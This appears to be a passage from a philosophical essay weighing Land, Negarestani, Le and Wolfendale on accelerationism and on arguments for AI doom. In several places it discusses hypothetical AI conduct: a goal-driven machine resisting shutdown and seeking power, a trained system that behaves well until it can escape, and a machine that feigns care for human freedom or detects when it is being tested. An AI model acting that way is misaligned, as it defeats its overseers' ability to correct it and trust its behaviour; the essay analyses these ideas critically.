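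This also answers Land's argument that intelligence is everyone's real goal, since an agent can want intelligence as a means to all its other goals without wanting it more than them. An agent might come to value intelligence for itself, as misers value money, but Land has not shown that it must.

Negarestani argues that a feedback loop cannot set the norms by which we judge its results. Audio feedback, for example, makes a loudspeaker's howl louder, but nothing in the circuit makes a louder howl better. Land describes improvement as absolute but obscure. Negarestani replies that if nobody can say what has improved, nobody can defend the change as an improvement, and people can only submit to it.

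Land could avoid much of this criticism by dropping the word "improvement" and only predicting what will happen. We could then test his prediction like any other, but he would have no grounds for telling anyone to welcome the outcome or for mocking those who try to prevent it.

### Le's defence of Land

Le wrote his defence of Land six years before Negarestani's essay, in reply to *Intelligence and Spirit*, which never mentions Land by name. He argues that neorationalism is a return to humanism. Le says that Negarestani, by making language and community necessary for every mind, mistakes one local kind of intelligence for the only kind. His counterexample is Bitcoin, which distinguishes real payments from false ones without discussion by a community of rational agents, and avoids the errors and biases of such discussion. More generally, Le thinks reality is a better test of ideas than people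 are. He concludes that the dispute is a matter for demonstration and that "only time will tell".

Le's defence bears most directly on two of Negarestani's claims, that winning is not justification and that a loop cannot set its own standards. If a machine separates truth from error more reliably than we do, its success seems to be a reason to believe it. Le also repeats the Pythia argument, which the oxygen example answers. He does not show what markets select for or how prices could count as reasons.

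Bitcoin is a weaker counterexample than Le needs. The blockchain can show that a coin moved from one account to another, but not whether the new owner stole it. People also wrote its rules and can disagree about them. In 2017 a dispute over how much data each block should hold split Bitcoin into two currencies. Both ledgers were valid under their own rules, so checking them could not settle which rules were better.

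Le has a stronger point about tests in general. People can defend a bad theory for decades, and an experiment that does not depend on their agreement may be the only thing that stops them. Negarestani can accept this, since he already asks for replication. But somebody has to decide what an experiment would show and notice when the apparatus is broken. In the 2025 essay he says the appeal to time undermines itself, because anyone who makes it gives a reason for trusting time while pretending that reasons are obsolete.

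Moynihan (2019), in *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, describes the disagreement as one between intelligence as "the power to be correct" and intelligence as "mere power". Le wants Land's machines to be correct, since he praises them for getting nearer to the real than we can. To justify that praise, he needs a standard of correctness as well as a record of victories.

Negarestani expects Landians to answer that he wants to make the future a slave to the present. He replies that a new mind could stay open to correction without obeying our norms. A Landian could still object that a superior mind might be unintelligible to us. But if we could not understand such a mind at all, it is hard to see how we could know it was superior and not just stronger.

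In his 2026 essay, the latest version of his case, Le spends more time than before distinguishing Land from others who call themselves accelerationists. White supremacist terrorists want to provoke a collapse and build an ethnostate, while Silicon Valley's "effective accelerationists" expect technology and markets to serve humanity. Land differs from both because he does not want to preserve any human population. In a later passage, quoted in Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026), Le says that Land is committed to an inhuman "knowing of the real" and that all we can contribute is to get out of the way. This makes Land more consistent than his imitators, but it does not answer Negarestani, who would ask what makes the result knowledge.

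### Two inhumans

Negarestani therefore distinguishes two ideas of the inhuman. Land takes it to be an outside force whose judgment on us we cannot contest, while Negarestani takes it to be the power of revision within human beings. Negarestani accepts that there is an outside, since reality always exceeds our accounts of it. But he thinks Land values the shock for its own sake when reality upsets those accounts, whereas he wants us to work out what went wrong and change our commitments, as he had already urged in "The Labor of the Inhuman".

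In place of Land's politics, Negarestani wants institutions that keep power open to challenge and repair. Their rules would let people challenge a claim, get a reply, and find a record of what changed as a result. He does not propose to put every question to a vote, and he concedes that majorities can be stupid and that powerful groups can capture institutions.

Negarestani illustrates the need for such rules with a puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Some philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left and wait for the one on their right, they wait forever. Nobody has to be greedy or stupid for this to happen. A small change in the rules, such as having one philosopher reach for the right-hand fork first, prevents it. He concludes that leaving everyone to act without constraint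 does not make them free.

Land's best objection to this programme is that deliberation takes time, and acceleration is using up the time that remains. "Doing anything, at this point, would take too long," he writes in his introduction to accelerationism. Negarestani's answer is to build the procedures in advance. He says thinking is less like a steering wheel than like the design of the steering gear. Stock exchanges, for example, already halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. But someone had to foresee that kind of crash, and Negarestani does not explain how institutions would catch an unforeseen failure in a system that changed faster than people could study it.

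### Wolfendale's other acceleration

Wolfendale keeps the word "accelerationism" but gives it a different aim. In a blog post and again in *The Revenge of Reason*, he rejects the view, often held by critics, that accelerationists want to make capitalism worse until people revolt. The *u acc primer* quotes one such critic, Malcolm Harris, from his review of Urbanomic's accelerationist reader. On his reading, capitalism shrinks the workers' share until they see that the owners are parasites and expropriate them. Wolfendale, as quoted by Newson in *Artificial reason*, instead compares the end of capitalism with the end of feudalism, which was "a complex process" and not a sudden break. He thinks we can and should speed such a process up, which does not require anyone to become poorer first.

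Wolfendale's essay *Prometheanism and Rationalism*, on Urbanomic's site, explains why he thinks the process might already have begun. Since the collapse of communism, he says, people have been unable to imagine anything after capitalism, a condition Mark Fisher called capitalist realism. Even the financial crisis soon came to seem normal. But Wolfendale sees a network of self-reinforcing tendencies whose effects will be "impossible to normalise in the long run". He shares Land's interest in such processes but rejects his conclusion that we should let them run. Prometheanism is the view that no natural or given limit is in itself a reason against remaking ourselves and the world, and Wolfendale applies it to capitalism as well as to biology.

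In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for a left accelerationism that would free technology from capitalism. Land dismissed the separation as artificial, because anything that can keep acceleration going is by its nature capital. This makes his claim true by definition. If a publicly owned laboratory kept acceleration going, Land would have to call it capital too, so we can't conclude anything from his claim about private ownership or markets, which the left accelerationists want to change.

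Newson finds the project heavy on rhetoric and light on economics and tactics, and she doubts that Wolfendale's idea of freedom leads to left-wing politics. If free beings may overcome any natural limit, a right accelerationist can treat our dependence on one another as one more limit. Wolfendale would reply that our power to understand and change ourselves depends partly on our power to do so collectively. Newson says that his account does not make this dependence necessary.

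Wolfendale's reply is stronger than she allows, though it does not establish the case for socialism. If people learn to reason by answering to others, as Wolfendale and Brandom hold, someone who escaped all such dependence would lose the freedom to question their own goals. So this dependence is not an obstacle in the way that disease is. But a few hundred rich people in a private city could hold one another to account while everyone else worked for them. To object, Wolfendale needs his further principle that we should promote the freedom of others as well as our own. A right accelerationist could accept that principle and still claim that markets free more people than socialism does. Wolfendale's account of freedom cannot settle this economic dispute.

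Land would not use Newson's argument. He cares little for individual freedom and, according to Le, he rejects the separation of facts from values that Newson attributes to both left and right accelerationists. The opponent she describes is closer to a Silicon Valley libertarian than to Land.

Wolfendale and Negarestani offer different alternatives to Land's politics. Suppose an AI system came to decide who gets credit in a whole country. Land would allow this if the system out-competed the banks. Wolfendale would ask whether it made people freer to choose how to live and helped to move the economy beyond capitalism. Negarestani would ask whether a refused borrower could find out why, challenge the decision and get the system changed. A private lender might pass Negarestani's test without bringing the end of capitalism any closer, while a state bank might fail it.

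## The case against predictions of AI doom

Land welcomes a machine intelligence that nobody controls, while others expect a similar one to kill us. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should build superhuman AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think losing control of it is the default outcome.

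Part of the argument for doom is that human values are fragile. A good life has many ingredients, and Yudkowsky thinks a machine that had learned most of them could still ruin our lives by optimising for a slightly wrong version. A machine told to keep us happy might lock us up and stimulate the pleasure centres of our brains. Developers also can't just write the right goals into a modern AI system. They train it until it behaves well, but it might stop once it can escape.

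Bostrom adds instrumental convergence, his name for Omohundro's point that very different goals require the same means, such as power. Even without any hostility towards us, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would have reason to resist being switched off, since that would mean fewer paperclips, and to seek power, since that would let it make more.

The machine might also improve very quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed us at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. He called this an intelligence explosion. If it happened fast enough, we would have no chance to correct our first mistake.

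A review in Lawfare calls the AI doom thesis unproven. The thesis depends on how hard it is to align an AI with our values, whether a misaligned AI could defeat us, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman one. Wolfendale starts with a more basic issue, the picture of reasoning and choice that he thinks the argument assumes.

### Naive rationalists and popular romantics

In the Aeon essay, Wolfendale describes a culture war over AI between "naive rationalists" and "popular romantics". Naive rationalists think machines differ from us mainly in degree, and that more data and computing power will close the gap. He counts Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind among them. Popular romantics think machines will always lack something, such as emotion, imagination or a living body. His examples are the writer Ted Chiang, the linguist Emily Bender and the philosopher Alva Noë.

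He finds both tendencies in Leibniz, who dreamt of a universal calculus that would settle every dispute. But Leibniz also imagined enlarging a thinking machine to the size of a mill and walking around inside, and he thought we would see moving parts but nothing that explained experience.

Wolfendale is a computationalist, so he rejects the romantics' view that some part of us cannot be mechanised. He says in his commentary on *The Revenge of Reason* that theories of embodiment have made the body mysterious and almost sacred, and that he wants to describe it in more abstract, computational terms. He disagrees with the rationalists about what there is to mechanise. They look for a way to calculate the best choice, but he thinks that in science, art and politics there often isn't one.

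"Naive" is a poor description of some of these people. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop superhuman AI from being built partly because they think nobody knows how to specify what we value. Wolfendale also thinks nobody can write our values down once and for all.

### Learning without new concepts

Wolfendale reads Yudkowsky as believing that decision theory and Bayesian inference together capture all of reason. A Bayesian gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose you think a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, and it lands heads three times. A two-headed coin was certain to do this, while a fair one had a 1/8 chance, so the coin is now eight times as likely to be two-headed as fair, which gives a probability of 8/9 that it has two heads. If it then lands tails, you become certain that it is fair.

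Wolfendale takes from the physicist David Deutsch the objection that Bayes's rule cannot supply new hypotheses. Suppose you start with two hypotheses about a coin, one of which is that it is fair. If the next hundred tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails, most people will suspect a trick, but the rule leaves you certain that the coin is fair. Similarly, Einstein needed a new conception of space and time before he could add general relativity to the theories physicists were considering.

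One way to fix this is to start with a much longer list. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue, explains the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's 1960s proposal to do Bayesian updating over everything a computer could calculate. In a simple version, the learner receives a string of 0s and 1s, runs every possible program and discards those whose output does not match. Each *n*-bit program gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. After 010101, a 10-bit program that repeats 01 forever still fits, and so does a 15-bit program that prints 01 three times and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2⁵, or 32, times the weight of the longer one, so if only these two remained, the learner would bet on a 0 at odds of 32 to 1. Such a learner would soon notice that the conjuror's coin alternates.

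No computer can carry out the full procedure, because there are infinitely many programs and Turing's result means that no general method can exclude all those that never finish. Wolfendale accepts that Yudkowsky and Legg treat it only as an ideal. His deeper objection is that each hypothesis is a whole program, which need not contain separate beliefs about water, proteins or planets. The learner doesn't have to define a problem to predict its input, so it never finds a better definition. Negarestani makes a similar objection in the journal Glass Bead, where he treats Yudkowsky's Bayesian programme as one of several attempts to build general intelligence out of induction.

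But Solomonoff's learner is mathematically guaranteed to have a total prediction error that exceeds that of any computable rival by at most a fixed amount. Since Wolfendale thinks minds are computational, he has to accept that the learner would eventually predict the world about as well as a physicist with Einstein's concepts. It might not hold those concepts in a form that anyone could discuss, which matters to neorationalists because they want reasons that others can challenge. But a machine that predicts well could be dangerous even if it has no concepts anyone could discuss.

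An AI may not need to be an ideal reasoner to be dangerous. Humans have driven many species to extinction with a mixture of habit, guesswork and occasional insight. Wolfendale expects machines to start inventing their own rules, so he can't assume that they will be unable to innovate. His objection counts against a theory of what reason is, but it doesn't settle what trained neural networks will be able to do.

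### Acting without a utility function

Wolfendale's objection to the usual theory of choice bears more directly on predictions of doom. Decision theorists often describe an agent by a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Wolfendale doubts that anyone could write such a function for us, because most of our actions do not optimise anything and our preferences change. Our preferences are also incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options we neither prefer one nor consider them equally good.

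In *The Weight of Forever*, a review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Wolfendale borrows an example from the philosopher Kieran Setiya. Becoming a philosopher may be neither better nor worse than becoming a poet. If we give both lives a utility of 10, a philosopher's life with a slightly higher salary scores 11 and beats the poet's. Yet someone torn between the two careers would probably still be torn after hearing about the higher salary, and a single set of numbers cannot represent that.

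Wolfendale says that our values seem fragile, and power-seeking seems inevitable, because we assume that an AI will be a maximiser. He has a good case about fragility, since a machine that maximises one quantity will sacrifice whatever its makers forgot to mention, while one that stops at a good enough result can leave most of the world alone. But developers train AI systems to score as highly as possible, which may make the systems more like maximisers than people are.

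Power-seeking is harder to dismiss. A political party has factions and no consistent ranking of outcomes, yet it seeks money and office because nearly every policy needs them. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli prove more generally that many decision procedures, including some far from optimal, tend to keep their options open. If people can easily redirect a procedure towards different goals, it will tend to do this for most of those goals. However, training may not produce a typical goal.

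In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow grants the doom argument's assumption that an AI would maximise utility, and asks which choices an ideally rational agent with random desires would favour. He finds that it tends to preserve its desires, leave less to chance and secure more choices for later. He does not find a general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and he thinks his results support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly. A maximiser might therefore seek less power than Bostrom expects, though an agent could also seek power without maximising utility.

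The kind of agent Wolfendale admires has its own motive for seeking power. A student who knows she may change her mind about her career has reason to save money and learn skills that would be useful in several careers. A machine that expected to revise its goals could reason the same way.

### Improving without limit

Wolfendale also doubts that superintelligence is imminent. In Aeon, he says that self-improvement has obstacles and trade-offs, and that humans can already improve themselves but "clearly aren't gods". An older forum post, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, describes one such trade-off. If a small gain in intelligence takes a lot of computing and time, a rational machine might do better to use the intelligence it has or get better sensors.

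Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how quickly the work gets harder. In an invented example, each version of an AI works 10% faster than the one before. If each improvement takes 5% more work than the last, it takes about 95% as long, and an endless series of improvements would take only 22 times as long as the first. Physical limits would intervene at some point, but perhaps not soon. If each improvement takes 20% more work, it takes 9% longer than the last, and progress slows down. Nobody knows the real figures for the whole path to superintelligence.

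The comparison with humans does not help Wolfendale much. A surgeon takes about thirty years to raise and train and cannot be copied, while people can copy a trained program in minutes and run it on faster chips. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* gives this answer to Deutsch, who saw nothing special about AI because "we already have billions of humans". Copies might also coordinate on one goal more easily than humans.

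A machine also does not need to be a god to be far beyond us. The AI researcher François Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower. MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that this idea describes humans well from a chimpanzee's point of view. Someone from 1517 would not have recognised some of the solutions of 2017 as solutions, even if they had been described in advance, because they rely on laws that nobody knew in 1517.

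Self-improvement can also start long before machines work alone. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" to include cases in which humans still do almost all the work. In that sense, self-improvement begins as soon as a company uses one model to help build the next.

If AI did a quarter of the research instantly, the remaining three quarters would limit the overall speed-up to about a third, well short of an explosion. If it did 90%, the limit would be tenfold. Wolfendale's obstacles could still matter in the remaining work, such as waiting for experiments to run, but he needs to say what they are and why they will last.

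In his review of MacAskill, Wolfendale makes a different objection, which he credits to Beau Sievers. MacAskill multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of an AI takeover that would prevent 10¹⁵ future lives. On this calculation, removing that chance is worth 10⁹ lives, ten times as much as stopping a pandemic that was certain to kill a hundred million people. A Bayesian can keep lowering the probability of a takeover but in practice tends never to reach zero. Wolfendale therefore worries that no conceptual argument against godlike AI, however good, could stop preventing a takeover from being the top priority.

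This is a good reason to distrust priorities that rest on tiny probabilities, but it does not apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think catastrophe is likely. Anyone who agreed with them would want to prevent it for the sake of people already alive, even without counting future lives.

### The perfect servant

Wolfendale is more worried about handing our choices to machines that cannot answer for them. When a program rejects a job applicant, the recruiter has not made the decision and cannot explain it. The engineers can describe how they trained the program, but perhaps not why it rejected this person. Critics of AI have pointed out that such systems absorb prejudices from their data, fail unpredictably and favour what is easy to measure. Wolfendale traces these problems to our giving a share in our decisions to agents that make mistakes but bear no responsibility. People may then be unable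 to challenge or correct the choices that shape their lives.

Wolfendale has another fear, which better programs would not remove. A perfect AI servant with no preferences of its own would give us the music, news and company we already like, and so leave us unchanged. He calls such a machine "A slave so abject it masters us." He thinks people deepen their tastes by having others assess and challenge them, and that we would lose this if we relied on media from these machines.

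In *To the shoemakers and the ship builders*, Tasioulas (2025) makes a related objection to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants AI to fulfil human preferences. Some of those preferences are racist or sexist, and Tasioulas says that ethics has to ask what we should prefer as well as what we do prefer.

The same concern leads Wolfendale to disagree with MacAskill, who fears that an AI could lock in bad values forever and proposes a "long reflection" in which humanity first works out the right ones. Wolfendale thinks the danger lies in locking in any values. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. He suggests that we start with what Friedrich Schiller called aesthetic education rather than with utility. For example, a fan of Black Sabbath may have reason to try the slower music of the band Earth and learn to like it. The fan can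 become a better listener even if there is no best possible record. Wolfendale does not explain how anyone would train a machine this way.

His account of choice also gives us a reason to want machine servants. If choosing uses up attention, a machine that dealt with insurance and phone contracts would leave us more time to think about how to live. So he has to distinguish the choices we can safely hand over from those that change us. His fear also doesn't replace the fear of losing control, since a society that had stopped questioning its machines would struggle to notice that one of them had begun acting against it.

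### Artificial persons as equals

Wolfendale's remedy is to build machines that are persons and treat them as our equals. A person can tell us that we have asked a bad question and take responsibility for that judgment. He hopes that artificial persons, whom he calls "Children by any other name," would pursue the things we value in new ways and look back on our culture as we look back on antiquity. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that autonomy alone can give a being moral standing, so we could owe artificial persons respect even if they felt nothing.

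Wolfendale's remedy would give us artificial persons as companions, but companies that wanted obedient tools could still make them. Treating artificial persons as equals would also require new rules. If an artificial citizen could copy itself a thousand times overnight, we would have to decide whether each copy got a vote.

It is harder to say whether such persons would be safe. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Anthony Aguirre distinguishes an AI that is safe from one that is under control. Parents, for example, try hard to keep their children safe, but their children do not control them. Wolfendale gives up control, so he needs another source of safety. He compares us to parents, but if the machines became much more powerful than us, we would depend on them as children do. Human children also stay weak for years while adults correct them, and an artificial child might not stay weak for that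 long.

An autonomous agent is not necessarily good. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* notes that most contemporary theories allow an autonomous person to have false beliefs, abject politics and serious moral failings. The paper defends a stricter view, on which autonomy requires responsiveness to reasons. Wolfendale's view is close to this, because he thinks a free agent must be able to assess its motives and correct its errors. But an agent can respond to many reasons and still fail to respond to the reason not to harm us.

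### A reason to promote freedom

Wolfendale thinks he can offer every free being such a reason. In *Why Does Anything Matter?*, which Urbanomic published as an excerpt from the book, he observes that we obviously care about things, from breakfast to geopolitics, and asks whether we can justify caring about anything at all. We can ask this about the value of things or the meaning of a life.

Wolfendale's answer, which Newson quotes in *Artificial reason*, is that "the only thing that matters necessarily" is "that something must matter". The argument seems to run as follows. A free agent can question any particular goal, so no particular goal matters necessarily, but the agent cannot choose at all unless it treats something as mattering. Whatever it cares about, it needs the freedom to work out what that is and to pursue it. Wolfendale concludes that we should promote our own freedom and that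 of others, whoever we are and whatever we want.

The claim that an agent who needs freedom must also care about the freedom of others needs more support. A burglar needs freedom to plan his burglaries, but that does not commit him to caring about the freedom of the people he robs. Wolfendale could reply that we learn to reason by answering to one another. This gives an agent a reason to keep some free partners, though a community of machines could find them among its own members.

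Newson objects that Wolfendale has only renamed what older philosophers called the good. She thinks the same problem affects theories that tell us to maximise utility, and Wolfendale himself calls his position "surprisingly similar to utilitarianism". The objection is a little too strong, because "promote freedom" rules out locking people up and stimulating their pleasure centres, which "promote the good" doesn't do until someone says what is good. But "promote freedom" doesn't tell us how to compare one person's freedom with another's, or whether a machine may restrict a few people now to free many later.

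In *The Weight of Forever*, Wolfendale argues against treating freedom as a quantity to maximise. He thinks it is beautiful that free beings exist but denies that anyone has to create them, and says that voluntary extinction "would be a tragedy, but not a crime". In his view, we are obliged not to harm our descendants and to leave them free to choose their own futures. This answers part of Newson's criticism, because respecting freedom differs from producing as much of it as possible. It also makes Wolfendale's imperative less demanding than the word "promoting" suggests.

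Some Kantians would reject Wolfendale's starting point. *The Value of Freedom* argues that only the capacity for moral autonomy has unlimited value, not the mere capacity to set one's own ends. On this view, Wolfendale would have to show that a machine could recognise moral demands before he treated its freedom as precious.

An agent could have a perfect argument for doing something and still not do it. People who know they should not lie still lie when it suits them. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, explains that anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis has to hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain an agent's final goals. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon point out that humans can reconsider their goals by asking whether they are morally defensible. A superintelligence might also have this ability, but that does not mean it would use it often,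 or that it would change its goals if it found them indefensible.

At least one prominent safety researcher has moved towards a bet like Wolfendale's. David "davidad" Dalrymple ran a British government programme that sought mathematical guarantees for AI. In July 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reported that he had turned to moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants, and now hoped that wise AI systems could be good. He put the chance of doom at 5%.

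Before taking the risk of freeing a machine, we would want evidence that it cared about our freedom. It could argue well for Wolfendale's imperative, but so could a machine that was only waiting for us to free it. We would learn more from how it treated people in its way when it thought nobody was watching, but a sufficiently clever machine might work out when it was being tested.
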